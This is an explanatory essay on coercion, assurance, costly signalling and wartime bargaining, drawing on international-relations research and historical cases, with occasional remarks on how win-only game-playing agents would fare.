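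Coercion includes deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which aims to make it do something or stop what it is already doing. In deterrence the punishment comes if the opponent acts, while in compellence it often continues until the opponent acts, as Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020). In 1956, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to compel Britain, France and Israel to end their military operations against Egypt. Compellence is harder than deterrence, and Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies that puts its success rate at about 35%.

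### When a target complies

Suppose that complying would cost the target k and that the threatened harm would cost it H. The target expects the harm with probability q if it defies the coercer and with probability r if it complies. Defiance then costs qH on average, and compliance costs k + rH. The target complies if

(q − r)H > k

Here q measures how credible the threat is. A low r means the target believes the coercer's assurance, the stated or implied promise that complying will end or avert the harm. The table shows some cases in which the target loses 3 by complying.

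| | q | r | H | (q − r)H | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable assurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Complies |
| Doubtful assurance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | Defies |
| Doubtful assurance, twice the harm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | Complies |
| More credible threat, hardly any assurance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | Defies |
| Harm certain either way | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | Defies |

The threat is the same in the first two rows, but the target chooses differently in the second because it is less sure that complying will spare it. A more severe threat can make up for this doubt, as in the third row, but no threat is severe enough to work unless complying makes the harm less likely.

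A target cannot be coerced if complying would be worse for it than the threatened harm. Because the difference between q and r cannot exceed 1, such a target will defy even a certain threat with a perfect assurance.

### Why coercion fails when interests are wholly opposed

Schelling adds that coercion requires the two sides' interests to "not be absolutely opposed", a condition that matters a great deal for agents trained on zero-sum games. If each side's greatest pleasure were the other's pain, they would keep hurting each other. Coercion can work only if the coercer values the target's compliance more than the target's suffering, and the target minds the suffering more than complying.

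If compliance is worth k to the coercer in a zero-sum game and inflicting the harm is worth H, the target loses k by complying and H by being harmed. The coercer would give up the harm in return for compliance only if k exceeds H, but the target would comply to avoid the harm only if H exceeds k. Both conditions cannot be true, so no such deal exists.

Suppose an agent in a war game can sink the enemy fleet, which would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, or spare the fleet in return for a port worth 3 points. It should sink the fleet. If sinking the fleet were worth 3 points and the port 10, the agent would gain more from the trade, but its opponent would refuse.

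The promise to spare the fleet would be worthless anyway, because an agent that had already received the port would still gain 10 points by sinking the fleet. Unless something forced it to keep the promise, it would sink the fleet whether or not the target gave up the port. That makes q equal to r, so the left side of the inequality is zero.

Attacking an opponent's queen in chess isn't coercion, because the player would gladly take the queen and the opponent saves it by moving it out of reach, not by earning the player's restraint. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, warns against the chess analogy in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion. In 1957 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, compared an effective strike on Soviet nuclear forces to checkmate, after which nobody bothers to take the king. A real opponent in that position can still refuse to give in,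 or lash out.

Some harm, such as burning crops far from the front, may cause great suffering without changing either side's chance of winning. For an agent that cares only about winning, H is then zero, so it has no reason to make such a threat or give way to one. Schelling made a similar point about drivers who force their way through a junction by risking a collision: "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

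### The assurance dilemma

Schelling stressed that a threat to shoot works only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot, but most later research focused on making threats credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), attribute this focus to the Cold War. When each superpower could destroy the other, it was easy to believe that neither would attack an opponent that had backed down. A state that faces a much stronger one has less reason to believe that backing down will prevent an attack.

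*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible. Massing troops on a border shows that a coercer is serious, but a state that had already decided to invade would do the same. In the table, such a move might take the target from the first row to the fourth, where the threat is 50% more likely to be carried out but the target defies instead of complying.

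A coercer may make demands only to justify an attack. But sincere coercers have trouble with assurance too. One common reason, in Pauly's account, is that they tie several demands to the same punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was under pressure both to give up nuclear weapons and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons would bring no relief, because the sanctions over apartheid would remain. A coercer can deal with this by attaching a separate punishment to each demand.

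Others besides the coercer may also be able to punish the target. Allies can attack on their own, and a legislature can refuse to lift sanctions. Before Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the Obama administration worked out with Congress how far legislators could interfere with sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against air strikes for the time being.

Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or more ambitious. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme but admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. Later in the decade, Saddam Hussein decided that nothing he did would end the sanctions, and told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 2003, by contrast, the United States and Britain showed Libya some of their intelligence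 on its nuclear suppliers. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, could then see that admitting to the nuclear programme would tell them little new, and he gave it up.

Pauly's evidence comes from archives, interviews and captured recordings, so Pauly can compare what leaders believed before and after they gave way. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly finds that concessions followed improvements in assurance more closely than increases in the threat. This is good evidence about how particular leaders reasoned, but it covers only four countries, and one episode fits the finding less well. Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003, after the US invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly argues that a severe enough threat makes a target accept a greater risk of being punished even if it concedes, as in the third row of the table. Iran's concessions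 were also partial, and its leaders soon tentatively sought assurances.

An assurance can be believable and still turn out to be false. In 2011, eight years after the deal with Libya, US and British aircraft helped topple Qaddafi. North Korean officials have since cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep their weapons, so the broken promise probably raised r for other targets.

The same logic applies to less violent coercion. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore each victim's data, but made little effort to restore any. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid, roughly one in 800. The threat was credible because the hackers had already locked the files, but paying hardly improved the chance of getting them back.

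Pauly also reinterprets two crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove US missiles from Turkey. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was ready to withdraw his missiles for the promise alone. In 1941, by contrast, Japan offered concessions while under a US oil embargo, and President Roosevelt responded with further demands in September and November. Japan's leaders came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they did. This belief removed one reason to keep negotiating, though Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain their decision to attack the United States.

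In historical cases, the assurance rarely varies while the threat stays fixed, so Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. They randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

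A record of keeping to the deal made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. It raised their confidence in China's assurances but had no detectable effect on how credible they found its threat. On balance, military superiority also made respondents less willing to resist. On scales from 0 to 4, it raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.40 but lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.18.

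Greater power undermined assurance, as the theory predicts, but it still helped China on balance in this scenario. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power might do more harm than good when a threat is already highly credible, but they did not test this. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### Why powerful states' threats often fail

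Coercion doesn't seem to depend mainly on strength, because even the United States usually fails at it. According to figures that Pauly collects, US threats have worked 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger coercers in general have succeeded 36% of the time. Nuclear weapons don't seem to help much. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority over their opponents.

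One explanation is that powerful states ask for more. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, works out when a coercer that is unsure of its target's costs of war will gamble on an ambitious demand, as A did in the earlier example, instead of making a safe one. A target is weak if those costs are high and tough if they are low. The coercer gambles if the chance that the target is tough is below

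(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

With A's cost at 0.1 and B's at either 0.2 or 0.05, the threshold is 0.15/0.3, or 50%, and the chance that B is tough is only 30%. Now suppose that A is weaker, with a 40% chance of winning instead of 70%. War costs A 0.2, and A can impose costs of only 0.1 on a weak opponent and 0.025 on a tough one. The threshold falls to 0.075/0.3, or 25%, which is below the 30% chance that B is tough, so A makes the safe demand, 0.425, and B always accepts.

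The stronger coercer gets 0.81 of the prize on average, compared with 0.425 for the weaker one, even though the stronger one fails 30% of the time and the weaker one always succeeds.

The threshold does not depend on A's chance of winning. If that chance rises and the costs of war stay the same, A demands correspondingly more and runs the same risk of refusal. Greater strength makes coercion more likely to fail only because it lowers A's costs of war and widens the gap between weak and tough targets.

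Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939 show that a coercive threat can fail even when the war that follows achieves its aim. He expected an easy victory, so he passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet Union ended up with more territory than it had first demanded.

Sechser draws on 210 episodes from a dataset introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. The dataset covers cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of military force. Stronger challengers did worse. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva objects that the data, taken at face value, would make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy", which the post treats as absurd.

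The objection is a good reason not to treat the success rate as a measure of leverage. In the worked example, weakness raises the success rate but lowers the payoff. Weak states may also make threats only when their prospects are unusually good, and strong states may often get their way without making threats. The data are consistent with Sechser's explanation but don't rule out these others.

Fear of future demands gives targets another reason to resist. If a second dispute may follow, a weak target can gain by refusing now and appearing tough. In the original example, a weak B would accept a demand of 0.9 in a single dispute. But if a later dispute is worth half as much to it as the present one, it will accept no more than 0.825. *Goliath's Curse*, also by Sechser, argues that challengers could offset this concern about reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but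 that strong challengers lack the information to do so.

Cebul and colleagues think the explanation can be simpler. The target may have no hope of deterring later demands, and resist because it expects them whether or not it gives in. A coercer may be able to satisfy a target worried about its reputation with a smaller demand or a side payment, but a target that expects endless demands needs evidence that the coercer will stop.

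### Denial, punishment and Rolling Thunder

Research on bombing offers a better defence of win probability. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns. He distinguished punishment, which tries to make resistance too painful, from denial, which tries to convince the opponent that its military strategy will fail. He found that punishment with conventional bombs rarely worked, and that coercion tended to succeed when it threatened the opponent's ability to take or hold territory. If Pape is right, an agent that learns to win battles also learns much of what it needs to coerce.

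In Fearon's model, B will concede up to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and b is B's cost of fighting. Suppose that p is 0.5, b is 0.1 and A demands 0.7. B refuses, because it will concede at most 0.6. A can change B's mind by destroying supplies until p reaches 0.6, or by inflicting suffering until b reaches 0.2. Either would raise the most B will concede to 0.7. Pape's finding implies that bombing can usually raise p more easily than b, because states that fight over territory will put up with a great deal of pain.

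Operation Rolling Thunder, the US bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968, is the standard example of failed punishment. The Johnson administration wanted the North to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. It began with limited strikes, increased them gradually and paused several times to give the North a chance to negotiate. US aircraft dropped more than 600,000 tons of bombs, but the North increased the number of troops it sent south.

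Washington was asking North Vietnam's leaders to give up on unifying their country, so k was very large. Biddle uses this war to warn that a stake that looks limited to the coercer may not look limited to the target. Assurance was probably not the main problem, because the pauses at least showed that Washington could stop.

Pape disagreed with the many air force officers who blamed the gradual approach and thought heavy bombing at the start would have worked. He argued that the insurgents fought mostly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from the North, so even heavy bombing could do little to stop them. In 1972 the North launched a conventional offensive with tanks and artillery, which needed a steady supply of fuel and ammunition. US bombing seriously damaged the offensive, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1973. The comparison supports Pape, but it isn't a clean test,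 because the United States had also reduced its demands. The agreement allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South.

Schelling had already conceded part of Pape's point when he wrote that bombing and blockade could not coerce Germany in either world war before the Allies had defeated its armies, at least with the weapons they had. The two disagree more sharply about Japan in 1945. Schelling regarded the atomic bombs as coercion by terror, whereas Pape thought Japan surrendered mainly because its leaders no longer believed they could defend the home islands.

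Even if denial is the better method, the coercer must both raise its chance of winning and make a demand that the opponent can accept. An agent that values only complete victory is in effect demanding the whole prize, so B will give in only if p + b is at least 1. If b is 0.1, that requires a 90% chance of winning. If the agent could settle for 0.7 of the prize, a 60% chance would be enough.

Coercion also requires the agent to stop once its opponent concedes. For Pape, coercion succeeds when an opponent gives in while it could still have kept fighting. A win-only agent that has reached a 60% chance of winning still gains by pressing on to 90%, and an opponent that expects this gains nothing by conceding.

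A side that cannot win militarily gains nothing by trying to raise its chance of winning, but it can sometimes coerce a much stronger opponent by inflicting harm. Jewish militants in Palestine could not expel the British in the 1940s, but they could make staying painful. Schelling describes the Algerian war of independence as a contest over which side would first find the suffering unbearable. In Biddle's account, North Vietnam never came close to destroying the US forces, but it eventually coerced the United States in the same way, by making victory require greater losses than Americans were willing to accept.

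## How fighting and restraint convey resolve

North Vietnam outlasted the United States because it was willing to suffer more for what was at stake, but neither government could know in advance how much the other would endure. Both had reason to exaggerate their resolve, so each had to infer the other's from its actions.

### Costs that a bluffer would avoid

An irresolute government can threaten to fight just as easily as a resolute one, so a costly signal is more informative because it is an act that a less resolved government would be unwilling to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by taking a step such as mobilising troops, which they pay for at once, whatever happens afterwards. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that people at home will punish them if they back down.

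In this invented example, a disputed province is worth 10 to a resolute government and 4 to an irresolute one. A war would win it for certain but cost 6. The table shows what each government ends up with if it sends no signal, if it sinks a cost of 4, and if it ties its hands so that backing down costs 3.

| | Opponent concedes | Government fights | Government backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resolute**, no signal | 10 | 4 | 0 |
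| **Resolute**, sinks 4 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| **Resolute**, ties its hands | 10 | 4 | −3 |
| **Irresolute**, no signal | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| **Irresolute**, sinks 4 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| **Irresolute**, ties its hands | 4 | −2 | −3 |

An irresolute government has no reason to sink 4, because it gains nothing even if the opponent concedes at once. A resolute one still gets 6 in that case, which is better than the 4 it would get from fighting. Tying hands instead changes what the government will do. Once the irresolute government has made its commitment, fighting (−2) is better than backing down (−3), so its threat is no longer a bluff.

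The example illustrates Fearon's two main results. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then give way when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing when the commitment succeeds, but this creates a greater risk of war. If the opponent turns out to be resolute and refuses to give way, an irresolute government with tied hands fights a war it would otherwise have avoided.

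Some statements convey resolve even though making them does the speaker no direct harm. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, considers a side that chooses how much to ask for. If it asks for everything, it may lose a compromise that the opponent would have offered in response to a smaller demand. A less resolute side values that compromise and may be unwilling to risk it, even though it could always avoid war by giving way. A sweeping demand can therefore be evidence of resolve.

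### How much one act should change a belief

Suppose an opponent thinks a government is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, so its prior belief that the government is resolute is 0.5. Resolute governments always mobilise in a crisis like this one, and irresolute ones do so 20% of the time. The chance that the government is resolute and mobilises is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the chance that it is irresolute and mobilises is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the opponent sees it mobilise, the belief that it is resolute should therefore rise to

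0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83

This can be enough to change the opponent's decision. If the opponent would lose 3 by conceding and 5 in a war, its expected loss from resisting is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 before the mobilisation and 0.83 × 5 = 4.2 after it. The opponent would have resisted before, but now it should concede.

How much the belief changes depends on how often irresolute governments mobilise. If they mobilised half of the time, the belief would rise only to 0.67, and if they always mobilised, it would stay at 0.5.

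Restraint is informative too. In this example, a government that does not mobilise reveals that it is irresolute, because every resolute government would have mobilised. Even if resolute governments mobilised only 90% of the time, a failure to mobilise would lower the belief that the government is resolute from 0.5 to 0.11. This puts pressure on leaders to act in a crisis even when they would rather keep the crisis quiet.

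Restraint can also be a costly signal, because an army that halts when it could take more territory gives up something an expansionist would want. If sides with moderate aims always halt and expansionist ones halt 20% of the time, an opponent who initially puts the probability that a side is moderate at 0.5 should raise it to 0.83 after seeing that side halt. This makes the side's assurances more credible. But the opponent may misread restraint. Hanoi could take the pauses in the US bombing as a sign that Washington was reluctant to go on.

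### Why poker players bluff

Bluffing has a different purpose in poker, which is zero-sum. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips. One player is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only that player knows which. The player can bet another 100 chips. The opponent then either folds, which gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, in which case the better hand takes everything. If the player doesn't bet, they compare hands for the original pot.

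The player should always bet with the winning hand. What matters is how often to bet with the losing one.

| Bets with the losing hand | Opponent's best reply to a bet | Bettor's average gain | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 50 | 50 |
| Half of the time | Folding and calling do equally well | 75 | 25 |
| Always | Call | 50 | 50 |

The bettor does best by bluffing with half of its losing hands. A bet then raises the opponent's belief that the bettor has the winning hand from 0.5 to 0.67. At that belief, calling wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 chips two-thirds of the time, so on average it does no better than folding. The bet gives the opponent some information, but not enough to help. If the bettor showed its cards instead, its average would fall from 75 chips to 50, and the opponent's would rise by 25.

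A poker player with a winning hand wants to look weak, because a call brings in another 100 chips. A resolute government wants its opponent to believe that it is resolute, because a concession is worth 10 and a war only 4, and it will accept losses to distinguish itself from an irresolute government. The opponent also wants to know which kind it faces, since it would rather concede than fight a resolute government. No government bluffs in Fearon's equilibria, but a poker player who never bluffs gives up a third of the possible winnings.

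The two games also differ in what players hide. In poker, players hide their cards, which determine who would win. An agent trained by self-play on wins and losses can learn to infer this kind of secret from its opponent's moves and to hide its own, and both skills are useful in battle. But because its reward includes no costs, neither the agent nor the copy it trains against has any resolve to discover, and training gives the agent no reason to look for it.

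### How battles and offers bring beliefs together

Many models treat war as a single event that ends the bargaining. Wagner (2000) pointed out in *Bargaining and War* that the two sides can keep bargaining after the fighting begins. On that view, the value of war in Fearon's earlier model represents the settlement a side expects before the war, along with the losses it expects before reaching that settlement. Fighting can change those expectations.

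The two sides can settle before their estimates match. In an earlier example, A put its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B put A's chance at 0.35, so A wanted at least 0.6 of the prize and B would concede at most 0.55. If a few defeats raise B's estimate of A's chance to 0.45, B will concede up to 0.65, which is more than A's minimum. The estimates still differ by 0.25, but this is less than the total cost of continuing the war, 0.3.

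Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, worked out how this learning might proceed. In the model, two sides, A and B, take turns making offers and fight a battle after each refusal. The war ends when they agree or when one side has lost all its military objectives. Only B knows how strong B is. Suppose that A would win any given battle with probability 0.7 if B is weak, 0.5 if B is moderately strong and 0.3 if B is very strong, and that A initially thinks these three strengths are equally likely. The table shows how A's beliefs change during one possible war.

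| What happens | B is weak | B is moderately strong | B is very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first offer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| B refuses an offer that only a weak B would accept | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A wins the battle that follows | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| B makes a demand that A is certain to reject | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A begins with an offer just good enough for a weak B. B refuses, which shows that it is not weak. A then wins a battle, which makes B look less strong, and A has to combine this evidence with the refusal. B makes the next offer. If B were moderately strong, it would propose terms that A would accept, and the war would end after one battle. A very strong B deliberately asks for more than A will accept, so they fight a second battle. A then offers terms that suit a very strong opponent, and B accepts.

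A would learn much more slowly from battles alone. If A ignored B's offers and refusals, winning the first battle would raise its belief that B is weak from 33% to only 47%. After winning seven of ten battles, A would still think there was a 30% chance that B was moderately strong and a 2% chance that it was very strong.

A weak B can easily make the same demand as a strong one, but it can't fight as well. A is about 30 times as likely to win seven of ten battles against a weak B as against a very strong one. Offers are informative in this model because refusing one leads to another battle, and a weak B would rather accept modest terms than keep fighting. Slantchev concludes that a side's willingness to fight may reveal more than the fighting itself. Leaders sometimes reason this way. In 1962, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, argued to colleagues that fighting India a little would help some people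 see things more clearly.

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, "warfare ceases to be useful when it loses its informational content." At that point the two sides agree closely enough about the odds of each outcome to settle, even if neither expects certain defeat. Two players in a zero-sum game who agreed that one of them had a 70% chance of winning would still have no reason to stop playing.

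The model also implies that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose. If A overestimates B's strength, a weak B can fight briefly and then accept better terms than A would have offered had it known the truth. B's chance of eventual victory is a poor guide to whether it should do this. The uncertainty hurts very strong states, which have to fight to prove their strength.

The terms also depend on who is ahead when the sides agree, even after they have nothing more to learn. This gives each side a reason to fight for a better position just before an armistice.

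Slantchev assumes that the sides are patient. If they care little about the future, better terms later do not justify fighting a battle now, so they settle sooner and learn less. Patience usually makes cooperation easier in models of international politics, but here it prolongs the war.

### Experiments on threats

Experiments can test several predictions of signalling theory on people. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) asked 1,707 American adults how likely one unnamed country was to carry out a threat to go to war with another over territory. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The experiments randomly varied the kind and size of the cost attached to the threat, with the size set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10.

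| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid at once and never recovered | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: paid only on backing down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment: paid over time, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: paid at once, recovered by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High levels of sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more believable, as Fearon's theory predicts. Low levels did not, though the small drops in the table could be due to chance. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal shows that a side is unwilling to send a stronger one. A game-playing agent that learned to send weak signals might therefore gain nothing from them against people.

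Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek argues that they are common in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the US base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation was unlikely to help win a war, but it would have made one less costly to fight. Just before Khrushchev proposed a peaceful settlement, he received several intelligence reports, including one that US hospitals were preparing for casualties.

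Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. More than half of Quek's respondents who read about a sunk-cost threat with a cost of 0 still found it credible. In Quek's earlier experiment with signalling games, from 2016, players with high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, roughly as the theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without one. Quek also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that fear of punishment at home for backing down had played a crucial role in any of them.

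In 1997, Fearon raised the related puzzle of why some leaders bluff if costly signals rule out bluffing. Their opponents may not draw the inference that the model requires, so an agent that relied on them to do so could end up in a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Evidence from past wars

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested whether battlefield events predict when wars end, using data on 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents in twentieth-century wars. He measured how much information the two sides had received by the number of days of battle. Ramsay reasoned that if fighting mainly reveals strength, more of it should make a war steadily more likely to end. If fighting mainly reveals resolve, the chance of the war ending should rise at first, as bluffers drop out, and then fall, because the remaining sides would have fought even with full information.

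The number of days of battle helped predict when wars ended, but the difference between the two sides' casualty rates did not. This counts against the idea that wars end when one side is hurt much more than the other. A war was less likely to end after a given battle if the side that started the war had been winning. This fits the view that the initiator is testing its opponent's strength and keeps fighting when the results are encouraging.

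Ramsay found no detectable effect of negotiations or mediation. This seems to contradict Slantchev's view that offers reveal more than battles, but Ramsay considers the measure of diplomacy poor. The data also leave out naval battles and mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel.

In *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) tested the same idea with data on when soldiers died in each war, and found that countries were more likely to make concessions after their battlefield results worsened.

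The most detailed evidence on negotiations comes from Eric Min's *Words of War*, which uses daily records of fighting and talks in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. Min measured how one-sided the fighting had been over the previous 60 days. In wars before 1945, each one-unit increase in this measure made talks 15% more likely to begin and made ongoing talks 27% more likely to end the war. In later wars, it had no clear effect on whether talks began but more than doubled their chance of ending the war, though this last estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from an 18% increase to a fourfold one. The balance over the whole war mattered much less than recent fighting.

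Min attributes the change after 1945 to outside pressure. Talks took place on 11% of war days before 1945 and 28% afterwards, and the share of talks that third parties brought about rose from 23% to 67%. Compared with a day without talks, the odds that the war would end were about 12 times as high when the two sides arranged talks themselves, but only about three times as high when third parties brought them about. A government under enough pressure will attend talks even if it has no intention of settling, so its attendance is weak evidence that it wants to settle.

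In their 1897 war, Greece and Turkey did not negotiate until the Turkish army had clearly shown its superiority. In the 1974 Cyprus war, which had similar participants, third parties instead kept the sides talking almost constantly, but the talks achieved little until Turkey had made major territorial gains.

Convergence would predict these results, but they don't show that a change in beliefs caused them. A government learns from a series of defeats that it is weaker than it thought, but the defeats also make it weaker. Either effect could lead it to accept terms.

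### Wars that continue after the sides have learned

If learning ended wars as easily as it does in Slantchev's example, very long wars would be rare, and most wars are fairly short. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger combined statistics on two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies, and concluded that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. Weisiger traces the exceptions, a small number of extremely destructive wars, to commitment problems. One of them, the war that Paraguay fought from 1864 to 1870, killed a larger share of the country's population than any other modern war did.

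Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) also found cases in which bad news from the front did not lead a government to seek terms. In May 1940, with France collapsing, British ministers discussed asking Italy to help arrange a peace. They had learned a great deal about German strength, all of it discouraging. They still fought on, partly because they did not expect Hitler to keep any agreement, a problem that more information about who was likely to win could not solve.

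When the sides have difficulty making commitments, they can also fail to learn how tough their opponent is. In Powell's 2004 model of learning while fighting, one side makes a better offer after each refusal, and the other side reveals how tough it is by how long it holds out. Rational opponents should learn quickly this way, yet many civil wars go on for years with hardly any serious offers. In *Fighting rather than bargaining*, Fearon considers the case where neither side can promise to keep its offer open. If rebels propose moderate terms, the government may conclude that they are weak and offer less. Both sides may then prefer to keep fighting, hoping the other will collapse.

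How long a war lasts also depends on what the sides are unsure about. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) shows that when they are unsure about military capability, wars can last a long time under reasonable assumptions, even if the sides can exchange offers frequently. Uncertainty about resolve alone should be easier to overcome. A side that knows it will soon improve its offer cannot persuade its opponent to accept a worse one now, so it may as well make the better offer immediately.

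If both strength and resolve are uncertain, each side can be confident for a different reason. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, analyses wars between unequal opponents, such as the United States and Japan from 1941 to 1945. In the model, the strong side makes a harsh offer because it hopes the weak side will collapse in the first battle, making concessions unnecessary. The weak side refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then find that its opponent lacks the resolve to continue. A single estimate of win probability would not capture the weak side's reasoning, which depends on when the strong side will tire of a war it could win.

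More opportunity to learn does not always reduce the risk of war, either. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa model states that can spend resources to gather private information before a crisis. The risk of conflict is highest when learning requires a moderate amount of resources, even though the states then learn less, and so hold less private information, than when it requires few.

Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, doubts that ignorance of relative strength explains many wars. In about a quarter of wars, one side had at least ten times the military capacity of the other, and the weaker side almost certainly knew it was weaker. Argentina, for example, must have known that Britain was stronger when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In Ramos-Mercado's model, there is a small chance that a side is obstinate, perhaps out of vengeance or ethnic hatred, and will never compromise. A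 weak state that is willing to compromise can exploit this by fighting on as if it were obstinate, and the longer it bears the losses, the more convincing it becomes. Greater military capacity makes war less likely to begin in this model, but once a war is under way, it does not make the stronger side more likely to get what it wants in negotiations.

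## Limited aims and the terms on which wars end

Even a side that could destroy its opponent may prefer to ask for less. In a note of 1827, Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, distinguished two kinds of war. In one, a side tries to overthrow its enemy so that it can dictate the peace. In the other, it wants only some land along the frontier, to keep or to trade at the peace talks. Limited aims are aims of the second kind, which stop short of destroying or disarming the opponent.

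Wagner's model of bargaining during war builds on a related contrast between "absolute" war, which aims to disarm the enemy, and the more limited "real" wars that states usually fight. According to Wikisum's summary, *Wagner*, the two sides can stop fighting at any point, and the war becomes absolute only if they never reach a deal. Most wars end before it is clear who would have won a fight to the finish.

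### What a beaten side can still trade

Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender* (1958) examines the four major surrenders of the Second World War, by France, Italy, Germany and Japan. According to Military Wiki, Kecskemeti argued that a side that surrenders avoids a last, chaotic round of fighting, while the victor gets what it wants without having to fight a last battle. The loser can therefore ask for something in return.

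Fearon's model gives the same result. Suppose A is certain to win (p = 1) but would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by finishing the war. Fighting on is then worth 0.85 to A, so B can keep up to 0.15 of the prize even though it has no chance of winning.

By June 1940 Germany had beaten the French army, but France still had a powerful navy and an overseas empire from which it could have continued the war. The armistice left a French government in charge of the unoccupied south, the empire and the fleet, which was to be disarmed in port. Japan was in a far worse position in 1945, but a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* argues that its government still had "important bargaining assets" because it could choose whether to cooperate. The United States wanted to bring its soldiers home, and destroying Japan slowly from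 the air would not have allowed that.

A winning side can refuse to negotiate terms. In January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. IRSEM's *How Do Wars End* explains this as a way to placate Stalin, who was demanding a second front in Europe and who they feared might make a separate peace. A demand for total victory can therefore be a way to bargain with an ally, but it gives the enemy less reason to stop fighting early.

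### How often wars end in settlements

Most wars between states end in some kind of agreement rather than in total defeat without one. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Pillar put the share at about two-thirds, according to Monotonous Menagerie (2012), and the publisher's description of *Words of War* gives the same figure for the last two centuries. Min's daily data in the book suggest a lower share, since 49 rounds of talks led directly to the end of a war, which is 53% of the 92 wars covered. The two shares presumably rest on different definitions of a negotiated ending.

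Pillar found that about two-thirds of civil wars, by contrast, ended in military victory, although *Words of War* notes that settlements have become more common since the end of the Cold War. Page Fortna's *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* (2009) finds that clear victories have also become rarer in wars between states since 1945.

A negotiated ending can favor one side. Min's data include the one-day talks in 1982 in which Argentina's garrison in the Falkland Islands surrendered to Britain. Even then, Britain wanted the islands back and did not need to conquer Argentina. Japan had beaten Russia repeatedly by the time of their 1905 peace conference, but it dropped its demand for an indemnity and took southern Manchuria, Korea and half of Sakhalin. A win/loss reward would give Russia −1 for that treaty, and the same −1 if Japan had taken all of Siberia.

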